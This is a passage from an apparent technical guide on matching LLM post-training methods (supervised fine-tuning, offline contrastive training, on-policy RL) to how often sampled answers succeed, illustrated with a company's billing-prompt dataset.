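Sampling settings can mislead too. Singh and Singh stress that a success rate applies only to a particular combination of prompt wording, token cap and answer checker. If the sampler cuts answers off at 256 tokens and the correct ones usually need 300, correct answers will seem less likely under the reference policy than they are.

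### From results to a method

A dataset often contains more than one case, so it makes sense to choose a method for each group of prompts instead of for the whole task.

| What the tests show | Reasonable first choice | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Successes are common among a few dozen reference samples | supervised training on the best samples | the $N$-fold ceiling, if one round is not enough |
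| Successes are rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but common in the dataset | supervised training on the successful answers | unwanted habits of the model that wrote them |
| Successes are rare in both, but the pairs point towards them | offline contrastive training | falling winners, and moving past the best answer |
| Sampling reaches successes and the scorer is reliable | on-policy training | batches without a success |
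| Nothing ever succeeds in samples or data | new data | whether the task is possible at all |

Tajwar and colleagues advise adding a negative gradient in the second row's case. The table differs from that advice because skewed data can be skewed towards the peak. The boundaries between rows are rough because they depend on how many samples a trainer can draw.

For the first 450 billing prompts, the company could start with supervised training on the roughly 3,200 successful answers in its dataset. It should choose the checkpoint by pass@$k$ rather than by loss. In the graph task of Chen and colleagues, coverage could get worse while KL kept improving, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL was not the best for repeated sampling.

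On-policy training with the script as the reward is a natural next step, because the supervised stage has made successes common enough to learn from. For prompts with a 0.1% success rate before supervised training, only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If supervised training raises that rate to 5%, 34% of groups contain one. Malladi and colleagues found that runs starting from a checkpoint with better coverage sometimes gained reward up to 2.5 times faster early in GRPO training.

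For the last 50 prompts, the company needs answers from another source, such as its own staff or the instructed version of the model. It should first find out why nothing succeeds. If the right amount depends on an account record that is not in the prompt, no preference method will help unless the record is added.
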